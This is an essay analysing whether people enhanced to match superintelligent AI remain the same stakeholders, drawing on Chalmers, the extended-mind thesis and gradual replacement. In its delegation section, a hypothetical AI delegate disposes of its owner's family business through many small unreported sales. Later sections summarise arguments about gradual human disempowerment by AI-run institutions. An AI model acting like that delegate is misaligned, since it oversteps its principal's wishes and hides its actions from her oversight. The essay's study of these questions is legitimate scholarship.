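# Whether humans who reach parity with superintelligent AI still count as human stakeholders

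## What it would take for people to match superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good imagined such a machine in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), roughly described it as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. People as they are now could not keep up with it, but some philosophers and technologists think people could one day change themselves enough to match it. Parity is the state in which some people, or beings descended from them, equal superintelligent AI in what they can think and do.

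A person would have to change a great deal to match a superintelligent AI. The resulting being may have little in common with the person who signed up for the procedure, and may not want what that person wanted. This matters to anyone who hopes to settle in advance how to share out the future. Such a settlement would treat humans as stakeholders, meaning those whose interests count and who have a say in how the future goes. A stakeholder's standing consists of the claims that come with that position, such as rights, property, a vote or a share in an agreement. If humans change past recognition, someone has to decide whether they keep their standing.

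The question is sharpest at technological maturity, when nearly every technology that is physically possible and useful exists. Before then, people may stay as they are because nobody knows how to change them. At maturity, any procedure that can raise a person to parity is available, and the remaining question is who that person would be afterward.

### Chalmers's four outcomes

Chalmers saw four possibilities for humans in a world with AI beyond the human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration. Under isolation, humans have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans and AI systems share a world and humans are the lesser party. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves.

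He dismissed extinction out of self-interest, and he expected many people to dislike isolation because it means shutting oneself off from progress elsewhere. He found inferiority harder to dismiss. He thought it might be unworkable, since the artificial systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he feared it would take away much of the significance of human lives. He granted that it would be more appealing if the AI systems valued human happiness above everything else, but he still much preferred a world of peers. His case for integration therefore works by elimination and depends mostly on rejecting inferiority, so someone content to live as a well-treated inferior would have no need of parity.

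Chalmers wrote that, in the long run, people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems through integration will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". This is a tentative claim about the long run, and it covers speed and capacity, not wisdom or good judgement. How plausible it is depends on how large the gap between people and these systems is and whether a living brain could ever close it.

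### How large the gap is

Neurons are slow compared with computer hardware. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the average neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fires only a few times a second. Even the cells that carry signals out of the eye average only about 50 spikes a second under strong stimulation, while an ordinary computer processor goes through several billion clock cycles a second. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second. Light travels at about 300 million metres a second, three million times as fast.

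Neither comparison measures intelligence. A processor does very little in one clock cycle, while billions of neurons work at the same time, so estimates of the brain's total computing power are high. *Artificial Stupidity* repeats philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of an upper limit of about 10^17 operations a second. But the brain is slow at doing one thing after another, and deliberate thought depends heavily on the speed of such sequential work.

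Zheng and Meister tried to measure this pace. They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignore variations that make no difference to the task, and express the result in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. The rate is similar when the fingers are not involved. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study the cube before they turn it, so the study phase can be timed separately. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and a record holder took some 5.5 seconds to absorb one of them, which is just under 12 bits a second. The champion at memorising a shuffled deck of cards reached about 18. Some rates in their survey are higher, with speech at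 39 bits a second and reading at 28 to 45, but all are far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses take in. At 10 bits a second, a person who studied day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites an objection to the figure of 10 bits a second by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who hold that the limit applies to deliberate cognition and leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the nervous system. This is a fair objection to treating the figure as a measure of everything humans do, but it does much less to show that human thought is faster. Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Parity with superintelligent AI is about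 plans, proofs and decisions, which depend on this slow, deliberate cognition. Zheng and Meister mention machine cognition at thousands of bits a second, but as a passing forecast about self-driving cars, not a measurement.

To reach parity, people would need to become more intelligent as well as think faster. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. A person sped up a millionfold could do a century of thinking in under an hour and still fail to grasp what a superintelligence grasps.

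### The routes, from shallow to deep

Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in how directly they involve the brain. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) recounts that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humanity's best chance was to merge with its machines. According to Torres, the versions of this merger Altman has described range from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading one's brain into the cloud.

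Using outside tools is the route that changes a person least. They keep their existing brain and rely on software, which may include AI systems that do the work for them.

Implants go a step further by connecting the brain directly to a computer. In 2026 they restore abilities lost to disease. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement. With 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that drives speech, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right. In November, The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reported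 that researchers at the same university had turned one patient's brain signals directly into intelligible speech and enabled another, a trained singer, to sing a scale. The company Paradromics announced in September that the first person with its fully implanted device had spoken in real time in her own words. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has worked with more than 30 participants and has permission from US regulators to begin its first pivotal trial. But Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that its device remains investigational and does not restore movement or natural speech. By the same arithmetic used for the typist, 56 words a minute is a little under 5 bits a second, about half a fast typist's rate.

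Musk wants implants to do far more than this, and has said that people need a high-bandwidth link to the brain to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second through such a link, and that he could just as well use a telephone. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why extra electrodes might not help much. An implant can record many signals, but software can decode only some of them into distinct states, and the person can recognise and confirm only a few of those as something they mean to say. For example, a word may be active in the brain's language areas only as a candidate that the speaker goes on to reject. Writing skills into the brain faces a similar obstacle, because one pianist's pattern of brain activity would have to fit another pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes.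 Jiang allows that an inner stream of thought may run faster than anything people express, since nobody has measured it.

Biological enhancement changes the brain's own tissue, through genetic modification or by adding brain organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, built a simple model to compare organoids with implants. Kitamura assumes that the thinking behind a person's valid consent must take place in that person's own brain. The brain can exchange only as much information with a machine as it can handle, so the person's capacity to give valid consent stays capped however powerful the machine becomes. Added tissue raises the cap because it counts as part of the brain, but Kitamura also assumes that adding more tissue poses more risk to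 the person's identity. Combining organoids with implants requires less tissue for the same total capacity and so reduces that risk. The model implies a tradeoff between relying on a more powerful machine, which leaves the person deciding a smaller share of what happens, and adding more tissue, which makes it less clear whose brain it is. These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not based on experiments.

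A more invasive method is gradual replacement. In the version Chalmers describes, tiny devices enter the brain, and each one attaches to a neuron and learns to imitate it. Once the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio, and this continues until no neurons remain. Chalmers argues that the person would most likely stay conscious throughout. Kitamura doubts that replacement can keep pace with AI because space in the skull is limited, but this objection has little force if the processing happens outside the head.

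Uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, either all at once or by gradually replacing the whole brain. The form that may come first destroys the brain. Technicians would freeze it, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. A method that spared the brain would need scans fine enough to follow individual synapses, and Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon. A faithful upload only reproduces the original mind, so it is not yet at parity. Its abilities increase when someone runs it faster, enlarges its memory or redesigns how it reasons. This is radical enhancement, and it would produce a posthuman, a being of human origin whose abilities are far beyond anything humans have had.

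These routes give some support to Chalmers's claim about the biological core. People with implants or added tissue would still think mainly with living neurons, at the speed those neurons allow. Jiang notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms hardly changed, possibly because brains have to keep pace with muscles. If so, engineers could not simply speed up a living brain. But this argument concerns only speed. It does not rule out a large, slow, well-designed biological mind that equals a superintelligence in depth, and it does not apply to people who would be satisfied to match AI in results and let machines do the fast thinking.

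### Three questions that people run together

Suppose someone takes the most radical route and becomes posthuman. Torres argues that uploaded humans would differ so much from biological ones that they would form a new species, "digital posthumans". That may be the right classification, but it leaves open whether the person has survived, and whether their values and standing have.

The question about the person concerns numerical identity, which means being the same individual rather than being exactly alike. A person can change greatly and remain the same individual. A woman of eighty is the same person she was at five, although she looks and thinks very differently. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead, even if his friends would struggle to tell. A perfect copy of a mind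 therefore does not guarantee that the person has survived.

Having a person's values is different from being that person, because a copy can have those values and the original can lose them. Standing is separate from both, since it depends partly on what courts, governments and other parties to an agreement are willing to recognise. The invented cases below show how some of the three (identity, values and standing) can be present without the others.

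| Case | Same person? | Same values? | Same standing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana enhances her mind a little every year for sixty years. She stops caring about her family and her faith. Her house and her vote remain hers. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boris uploads and wants everything he wanted before. A court rules that he died in the scanner, and his heirs divide the estate. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carmen's enhancement leaves her indifferent to other people. The other parties to a treaty strike her from it. | Yes | No | No |
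| Dov dies. A company builds a new mind from his diaries that wants what he wanted, and the state lets it take his property and his vote. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edith dies, and the company does the same for her. The state treats the new mind as the company's property. | No | Yes | No |
| Femi dies. An unrelated mind with aims of its own takes over his account, and the election office, which checks only account numbers, goes on counting his vote. | No | No | Yes |

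The answers about the person are stipulations, and some are controversial. Anyone who thinks uploading kills the person will say the court was right about Boris and that the being who lost the estate never owned it.

People treat identity, values and standing as one because in ordinary life a person's claims stay with that person, and no rival contests them. Chalmers imagines a case in which a computer runs an upload of Dave, called DigiDave, while the original brain and body, BioDave, live on unharmed. He finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave, although DigiDave presumably has some rights too. Standing goes with identity in this case, but Dave's values now have two beings to promote them instead of one. Before the scan, Dave could also sign a contract that gives DigiDave half of the house.

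## The view that people can match AI without being changed

Someone who only wants to match AI in results may be able to stay exactly as they are. In a talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished the labour a person or machine does, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. One person often fills all three roles, as when people work to feed themselves, but different people can also fill them. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value.

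Carlsmith thinks unmodified humans will eventually be unable to compete in almost any kind of work, but this doesn't mean that human values will lose too. He describes a world in which everyone has an AI assistant as capable as any rival. The assistant earns money, fights wars and protects its owner, then hands over the resources it gains, and the owner decides how to use them. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and in many ways flawed, and he doubts that good values would always win even if it worked, but he thinks its core idea is worth taking seriously.

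If this approach works, the hard cases about identity don't come up. The person has had no procedure that could raise doubts about whether they are still the same person, and courts have no new kind of being to rule on. The person's values may still change, but not because anyone has rebuilt their brain.

Still, parents who hire a strong guard do not become stronger themselves. To claim parity, a defender of this view needs a reason to count the AI's abilities as the person's own.

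### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark had offered such a reason in 1998, in *The Extended Mind*. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their main example. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, writes new information in a notebook. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's neurons do for her, and is therefore part of his mind.

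They call the rule behind this verdict the parity principle, which is unrelated to parity with AI. Under this rule, something outside the head is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside the head. In a passage that *Situated Psychology* reproduces, they write that "cognitive processes ain't (all) in the head". The notebook qualifies because Otto can consult it easily, relies on it and accepts what he finds there without hesitation.

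An AI system could meet those conditions better than a paper notebook does. Someone who has carried an AI assistant for twenty years, consults it many times an hour and trusts its answers seems to have a stronger claim than Otto does to count the tool as part of their mind. On this reading, a superintelligent assistant makes its owner superintelligent without brain surgery.

But philosophers disagree about whether even a calculator changes its user. On Gertler's account of the argument, a calculator that someone keeps clipped to them and uses constantly may be part of their cognitive system. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) sets out the more common view that a calculator produces the right answer without making the user better at mathematics, because it does the mathematics for them. The paper reserves "enhancement" for technology that changes how a person functions. Its wider term, "intellectual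 augmentation", also covers tools that only improve the results. If AI advisers are tools of this kind, they improve their users' decisions but not their ability to decide.

Kitamura separates technologies that add to the brain from those that replace part of it, and prefers add-ons because they have more room to grow. An external machine is an add-on that leaves the brain as it is, but in Kitamura's model a stronger machine does not raise the cap on a person's capacity to give valid consent. Kitamura also assumes that AI improves exponentially and that people adopt the least augmentation that keeps them competitive. Under those assumptions, implants are enough for a while, and then people have to start adding brain tissue.

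This result depends on Kitamura's premise that the thinking behind valid consent must take place in the person's own brain. Clark and Chalmers would have no reason to accept this premise, because if a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, a machine might do some of a person's weighing of reasons. However, according to *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, both hold that consciousness cannot be extended in this way because it relies on processing too fast and too high in bandwidth to run outside the body. The article argues that foreseeable technology could remove this obstacle. Until it does, extending a person's mind would greatly expand their unconscious thinking without speeding up their conscious thinking.

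Otto's case also differs from that of someone with a superintelligent assistant because he wrote the notebook himself, and it does nothing until he opens it. The assistant reaches conclusions its owner has never considered and acts on them while its owner sleeps. When the machine does nearly all the thinking, it is unclear whether it extends the person or the person extends it. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with distributed cognition, a related theory that studies how people and tools divide mental work and doesn't treat the individual as the only unit. Under that theory, a person and a superintelligent AI could form a brilliant system, but the brilliance might not belong to the person.

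### A thousand decisions and ten reviews

A hypothetical case shows how much a slow mind might contribute to a fast system. Gita and her AI delegate make 1,000 decisions a day about her money, contracts and legal affairs, of which she has time to review ten.

If she picks the ten at random, she sees 1% of what happens in her name. If the delegate makes ten decisions a day that she would consider wrong, the chance that her sample includes at least one of them is about 1 − 0.99^10, a little under 10%. On average she catches one bad decision every ten days, while 99 others go through. If the delegate speeds up to a million decisions a day, her ten reviews cover one in 100,000.

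Gita can do much better than checking decisions at random. The delegate could bring her the ten that matter most. If those carry 60% of the total stakes, she reviews 60% of what matters rather than 1%. Or she could review rules, and ten rules that each covered a hundred decisions would cover the whole day. Ministers and company directors work this way, and few people conclude that they are not in charge. So the small number of reviews doesn't by itself refute the view. But Gita relies on the delegate to judge what is important and to work out what her rules imply in cases she did not foresee. For example, the delegate could dispose of a family business she would never have agreed to sell, through two hundred small sales that each seemed too minor to mention.

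It's harder to see what she could do about decisions she cannot understand. Suppose the delegate proposes a merger, and following the full reasoning would take her a lifetime. She reads a summary and says yes. She would also have said yes to the opposite proposal if its summary were equally good, so her approval doesn't direct the decision. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so ten reviews a day give at most ten bits, and someone who always says yes contributes none. This habit doesn't require superintelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, reports that experts already see signs of "cognitive surrender", in which users let an AI tool replace their own thinking.

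Perhaps Gita should exert her influence earlier, by telling the delegate what she cares about. Erler and Müller describe proposals for a moral adviser that would work out what its user's stated values imply, using far more information than any human could handle. Other philosophers prefer a Socratic adviser, which questions its user and prompts them to think harder. The first kind could keep pace with other AI systems, but Gita could not check its work. The Socratic kind would leave the thinking to her and so move at her speed. Erler and Müller want these advisers to give a detailed justification for every recommendation, which helps only as far as the user can follow it.

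Research on meaningful human control offers a more promising standard. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that control should respond to people's reasons, not merely to signals such as Gita's approvals. By this standard, she could direct all 1,000 decisions without reviewing any, provided they would have gone differently if she had cared about different things. This is probably the best available reply to the worry about slow minds. But the standard is demanding, because the delegate has to be right about what she would want in situations she has never imagined.

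### Whether institutions would still need people

Even if Gita's delegate meets that standard, Gita still lives among companies and governments that have their own AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over these institutions even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
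2. People keep them in line partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because the institutions need human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour's share has stayed near 60% for over a century.
3. As AI takes over the work, both sorts of influence weaken. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result: they depend less on their citizens and can afford to ignore them more.
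4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A government that taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income relieves their poverty, but it no longer needs their taxes, and they now need its payments.
6. If the institutions drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

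Competition drives the process. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses to one that lets AI decide, because AI works too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds a stage before full automation, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams could beat unaided people while producing work that systematically departs from human values. Gita and her delegate are such a team, so their success alone would not show that her aims had prevailed.

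Tom Davidson replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can lose their wages but keep their wealth, because humans own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and AI that serves them well can invest it. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50%. Davidson also expects the leaders of the main states and AI companies to notice that they are losing control, because truthful AI would tell them, and thinks they are few enough to coordinate. Provided AI does what its owners want, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

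This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't show that most people would keep theirs. Davidson notes that only a small fraction of humans would own the capital assets that matter, and he finds the argument that people would lose power much more convincing when it is applied to everyone else. On his view, a few owners might match AI through their machines while the rest of humanity did not.

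Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as political movements and open conflict. In Jedlička's view, people would interpret what was happening to them and organise against it, so the trend might branch, reverse or break off suddenly. This is a fair criticism of any smooth forecast, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. One reason it might not, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, is that a state with AI police and soldiers could put down protests without needing anyone's cooperation.

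Both sides can use historical examples. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin that kings once owned everything and still ended up as figureheads. But English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, better illustrates a gradual loss of power. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

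Kulveit and colleagues recommend AI delegates as one way to strengthen human influence, but Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that delegates would help without being enough. Companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could pay for much more computing power. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them, but a cheap personal model would probably lose to a company's best one. Even if the models were equally good, a company's many AI systems could share information and work towards one goal, while the delegates of millions of people with different goals would struggle to coordinate. Kulveit calls this his best guess and says nobody yet has a good theory of how such bargaining would turn out. If he is right, people would also need a state that deliberately protects their power.

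### Whose power it is

Davidson doubts that handing decisions to AI is a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims could steer events better than they can. He thinks handing decisions to such an AI might increase people's effective control, and he compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He may well be right that the AI would make better decisions, but a ten-year-old with an excellent guardian has neither the guardian's abilities nor the guardian's power.

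The difficulty for anyone who says that people can reach parity unchanged is to show that the power of the joined system belongs to the person, and not merely that someone or something uses it on the person's behalf. Putting the person's name on the system isn't enough. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king cannot set a tax or spend the proceeds as he likes.

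A better sign of ownership is that the person can take the power back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Gita may have the legal right to dismiss her delegate, but if everyone she deals with has one, she would be unable to run her own affairs without one and could only exchange hers for another.

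Designers could try to protect that ability directly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that AI aim to preserve people's power to pursue a range of possible goals, so that it doesn't have to guess which goals they have now. Such an AI would leave Gita room to change her mind, but she would depend on the AI to maintain that room, and it would not give her the understanding to judge whether she still had it.

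Gita, who has chosen not to change, could live very well like this. The AI would serve her interests, and nobody could claim that she had become someone else. But a stakeholder has a say as well as interests, and a guardian's good service does not give a child a say. Children eventually grow up and take over from their guardians, but Gita will never be able to take over from the AI. The defender of this view therefore has to show that she is already in charge because the AI acts on her values.

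## The view that gradual change keeps the same person

Gita kept her own brain and let a machine do the thinking. People who want the machine's abilities for themselves will have to change, and a popular view is that they can do so safely if they change gradually. On this view, no small change ends a person's existence, so someone who reaches parity through a long series of small changes is still the same person.

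Chalmers has given this view its most careful defence. He argues first that people would stay conscious as engineers replaced their neurons with chips, and second that they would remain the same people. He needs both arguments because a mind could be fully conscious at the end of the process and still be a different person.

### Whether consciousness would fade

The consciousness argument relies on the idea of a functional duplicate. Two systems are functional duplicates if their parts affect one another and respond to the outside world in the same pattern, in enough detail that both systems would behave alike in any situation. A brain and a set of silicon chips could in principle share such a pattern. Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that they would then have the same experiences too. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of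 red.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person has no experience at all.
2. Engineers could then build a series of systems between the person and the duplicate. The first has one chip in place of a neuron, the next has two, and so on, and each chip responds exactly as its neuron did.
3. Somewhere in the series experience must disappear, either at a single step or by fading over many.
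4. It would not disappear at a single step.
5. It would not fade.
6. So the supposition is false, and the duplicate is conscious.

If premise 4 were wrong, swapping one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and swapping it back could restore it. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with a jump like that, and any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary. In a later version, he adds that engineers could divide the crucial part into ten smaller ones and replace those in turn. Repeating this either turns the sudden loss into a gradual one or makes all of consciousness depend on some minute component.

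For premise 5, Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms because his chips preserve everything he would have said, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and awake, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels, and he can never find out. Chalmers thinks this is very hard to believe, but he offers this as a plausibility judgment, not a proof.

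Some philosophers find it easier to believe that a person could be so wrong about their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, answers a companion argument, in which a person's experience would change back and forth without the person noticing. He sees nothing absurd in the idea that introspection would miss a real change. The same doubt applies to Joe, whose chips guarantee that he will report bright colours whatever he experiences. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe a test in which doctors put chips into the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and watch for signs that something has gone missing, including the patient's own reports. The test could expose a faulty chip, but a patient whose chips were perfect functional duplicates would report that all was well whether or not any experience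 was missing.

Premise 3 is also disputed. Chalmers suggests making it precise by measuring how much information a conscious state contains. This measure is high for an ordinary person and zero for an unconscious system, so along the series it either passes through the values in between or skips them. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes a third possibility. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that there is no sharp line between a brain with some chips in it and a machine with some neurons in it. Halfway along the series, it is then neither true nor false that Joe has the full, vivid experience. He doesn't have a dimmer one either, because the chips preserve the overall pattern and so leave no dimmer pattern for him to have. On this view, Joe's experience can disappear over the series without fading or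 ending at any single swap.

Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial. But someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can use them to keep that belief without accepting either result that Chalmers finds absurd. Chalmers's argument is still a strong reason to expect that silicon could support consciousness, though a person deciding whether to replace their whole brain might want more assurance than it gives.

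### Dave's hundred months

In the identity argument, Chalmers supposes that engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon duplicate each month, until none of the original brain is left after 100 months.

1. At every step, Dave after the month's replacement is the same person as Dave before it.
2. If that is so, Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original Dave. (When a is identical to b, and b to c, a is identical to c.)
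3. So Dave after 100 months is the same person as the original Dave.

It is hard to see how changing 1% of a brain could turn its owner into someone else. Anyone who thinks it could can consider replacing a single neuron instead. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, calculate that replacing a brain in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Over Dave's hundred months, the rate would be about 330 a second. If replacing any one of these neurons could kill him, a neuron's natural death might too, and everyone may already have died many times without noticing.

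Chalmers treats this as a conclusion nobody would want, but Blackmore accepts something close to it in *She won't be me*. She holds that a new, short-lived self arises each time she seems to be conscious, with no lasting self behind them. On her view, Dave loses no more through the chips than he would over an ordinary morning. Chalmers's own claim is compatible with this, since he says that Dave could survive gradual replacement at least to the extent that people ordinarily survive a period of many years.

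Chalmers strengthens the case by supposing that Dave stays awake throughout. He argues that replacing a neuron or two does not interrupt consciousness from one moment to the next. If it is never interrupted between moments, it is not interrupted over the whole process, so there is a single stream of consciousness, and a single stream means a single person. He thinks it would be uncomfortable to deny any of these steps. He is "reasonably confident" that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but much less sure about faster methods, partly because of an opposing argument about uploads that leave the original person alive.

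Chalmers also predicts that most people will accept this view once their friends and relatives have gone through the process and seem the same. He is probably right, and this would matter a good deal for standing, because neighbours and courts judge people by how they seem. But their seeming the same would be poor evidence that they had survived, since functional duplicates would seem the same whether or not the originals had survived.

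### The self as a pattern

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reaches a similar conclusion in *This is your brain on neural implants*, where he compares the matter in a body to the water in a river. The particles are replaced within months, but the pattern they form changes slowly, and he considers the person to be the pattern. On this view, adding nonbiological parts to the brain a few at a time would not threaten anyone's identity, since bodies already replace their parts all the time.

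Kurzweil had been less comfortable with this view in his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002). He thought that if someone copied him and the original then died, it would be the end of him, however well the copy impersonated him. But gradual replacement also leaves a new Kurzweil and no old one, so it seemed to be the end of him too. Because his body was already replacing itself, he asked whether someone else was constantly taking his place.

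His problem arises because he identifies a person with something that can have copies. Goldwater argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that uploading could preserve people only if minds were abstract objects, in which case one person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Turner and Schneider raise a related objection to the idea that the mind is a program, which is that programs and equations do not exist at any place or time, whereas minds cause things to happen and live through one moment after another.

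A defender of gradual change can accept these points and hold that Dave is one particular process, running in one place, rather than a pattern. The process keeps the same pattern while its material changes. This position is better than Kurzweil's, though it gives up the claim that preserving the pattern is enough. It may also ease a worry raised in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, which argues that people who hope to become posthuman need the pattern view to explain how they could survive the change, but that on this view, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, survival no longer matters in the way they suppose.

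### Parts that do more

Dave's chips do exactly what his neurons did, so after 100 months he has the same memories, beliefs and desires he would have had without them, and he is no more intelligent. A person who wants parity with superintelligent AI needs parts that do more than the old ones. Once a new part gives a different output, functional duplication can't be used to show that the rest of the mind has stayed the same. For example, a better memory might end a friendship that depended on forgetting, and a person who can follow an argument further may give up a belief as a result.

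Dave, like any upload, could be improved after moving to silicon with his mind intact. Chalmers's two arguments cover the move. He says little about the improvement, except that it is reasonable to hold that a person survives if engineers overhaul the mind one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. He extends this even to people who end up with a completely different cognitive architecture.

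Two stages of a life are psychologically connected to the extent that direct links join them, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits. They are psychologically continuous if an overlapping chain of strong connections runs from one to the other, even if few direct links remain. An example from the philosopher Thomas Reid in 1785 shows why the distinction is useful. A boy is flogged at school. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. If identity depended on direct memory, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy. An overlapping chain removes the contradiction because the general is connected to the officer and the officer to the boy.

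Suppose Hugo, unlike Dave, buys upgrades. Each month's upgrade alters 1% of his traits, chosen at random from all his tastes, loyalties, memories and habits of thought. Each trait has a 99% chance of being left alone in any month, so the share still untouched after n months is 0.99^n. This share falls more slowly than Dave's stock of neurons because some upgrades alter traits that earlier ones already changed. The table leaves out the changes that ordinary life would have made to either man.

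| Month | Dave's original neurons left | Dave's original traits left | Hugo's original traits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 88% | 100% | 89% |
| 69 | 31% | 100% | 50% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% | 37% |
| 229 | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 720 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% |

Hugo always shares 99% of his traits with the man he was a month earlier, so he stays psychologically continuous with his original self for as long as the upgrades go on. But after sixty years, on average fewer than one in a thousand of his original traits remains unaltered, so he is almost entirely unconnected to that original self despite being continuous with it.

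The model is crude. People don't have a countable stock of traits, an altered trait may be only slightly different, and a sensible engineer would not choose which traits to alter at random. Engineers could also protect some traits. If they protected 30% and kept altering 1% of the rest each month, Hugo would still have 37% of his original traits at month 229 instead of 10%, and he would never fall below 30%. The protection makes this difference, since small steps alone only delay the loss.

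Not every change is a loss, either. In *Self-building technologies*, Kammerer (2020) imagines a professor who sincerely believes that all races are intellectually equal but can't help thinking that white students write deeper essays. He starts using software that removes names and disguises phrasing that hints at a student's ethnicity, which brings his judgements closer to his beliefs. Kammerer argues that such technology can make people more coherent, more transparent to themselves and better able to control their actions, and that selves need a degree of all three. Some of Hugo's upgrades might work like this. If so, the model makes him look worse off than he is, because it counts them as damage. But a mind can also become more coherent around new aims, so Hugo could become more of a self every year and still end up with little resemblance to the self who signed up.

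### Growing up

Children go through a change on something like Hugo's scale, and their parents celebrate it. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) points out that adults have vastly greater mental powers than they had as infants and a different emotional life, and have lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent. He argues that if a standard of identity is loose enough for the infant to survive growing up, people should also survive other changes that are no more profound, including some that would make them posthuman. If the standard is so strict that the infant does not survive, then failing to meet it is no misfortune, because nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

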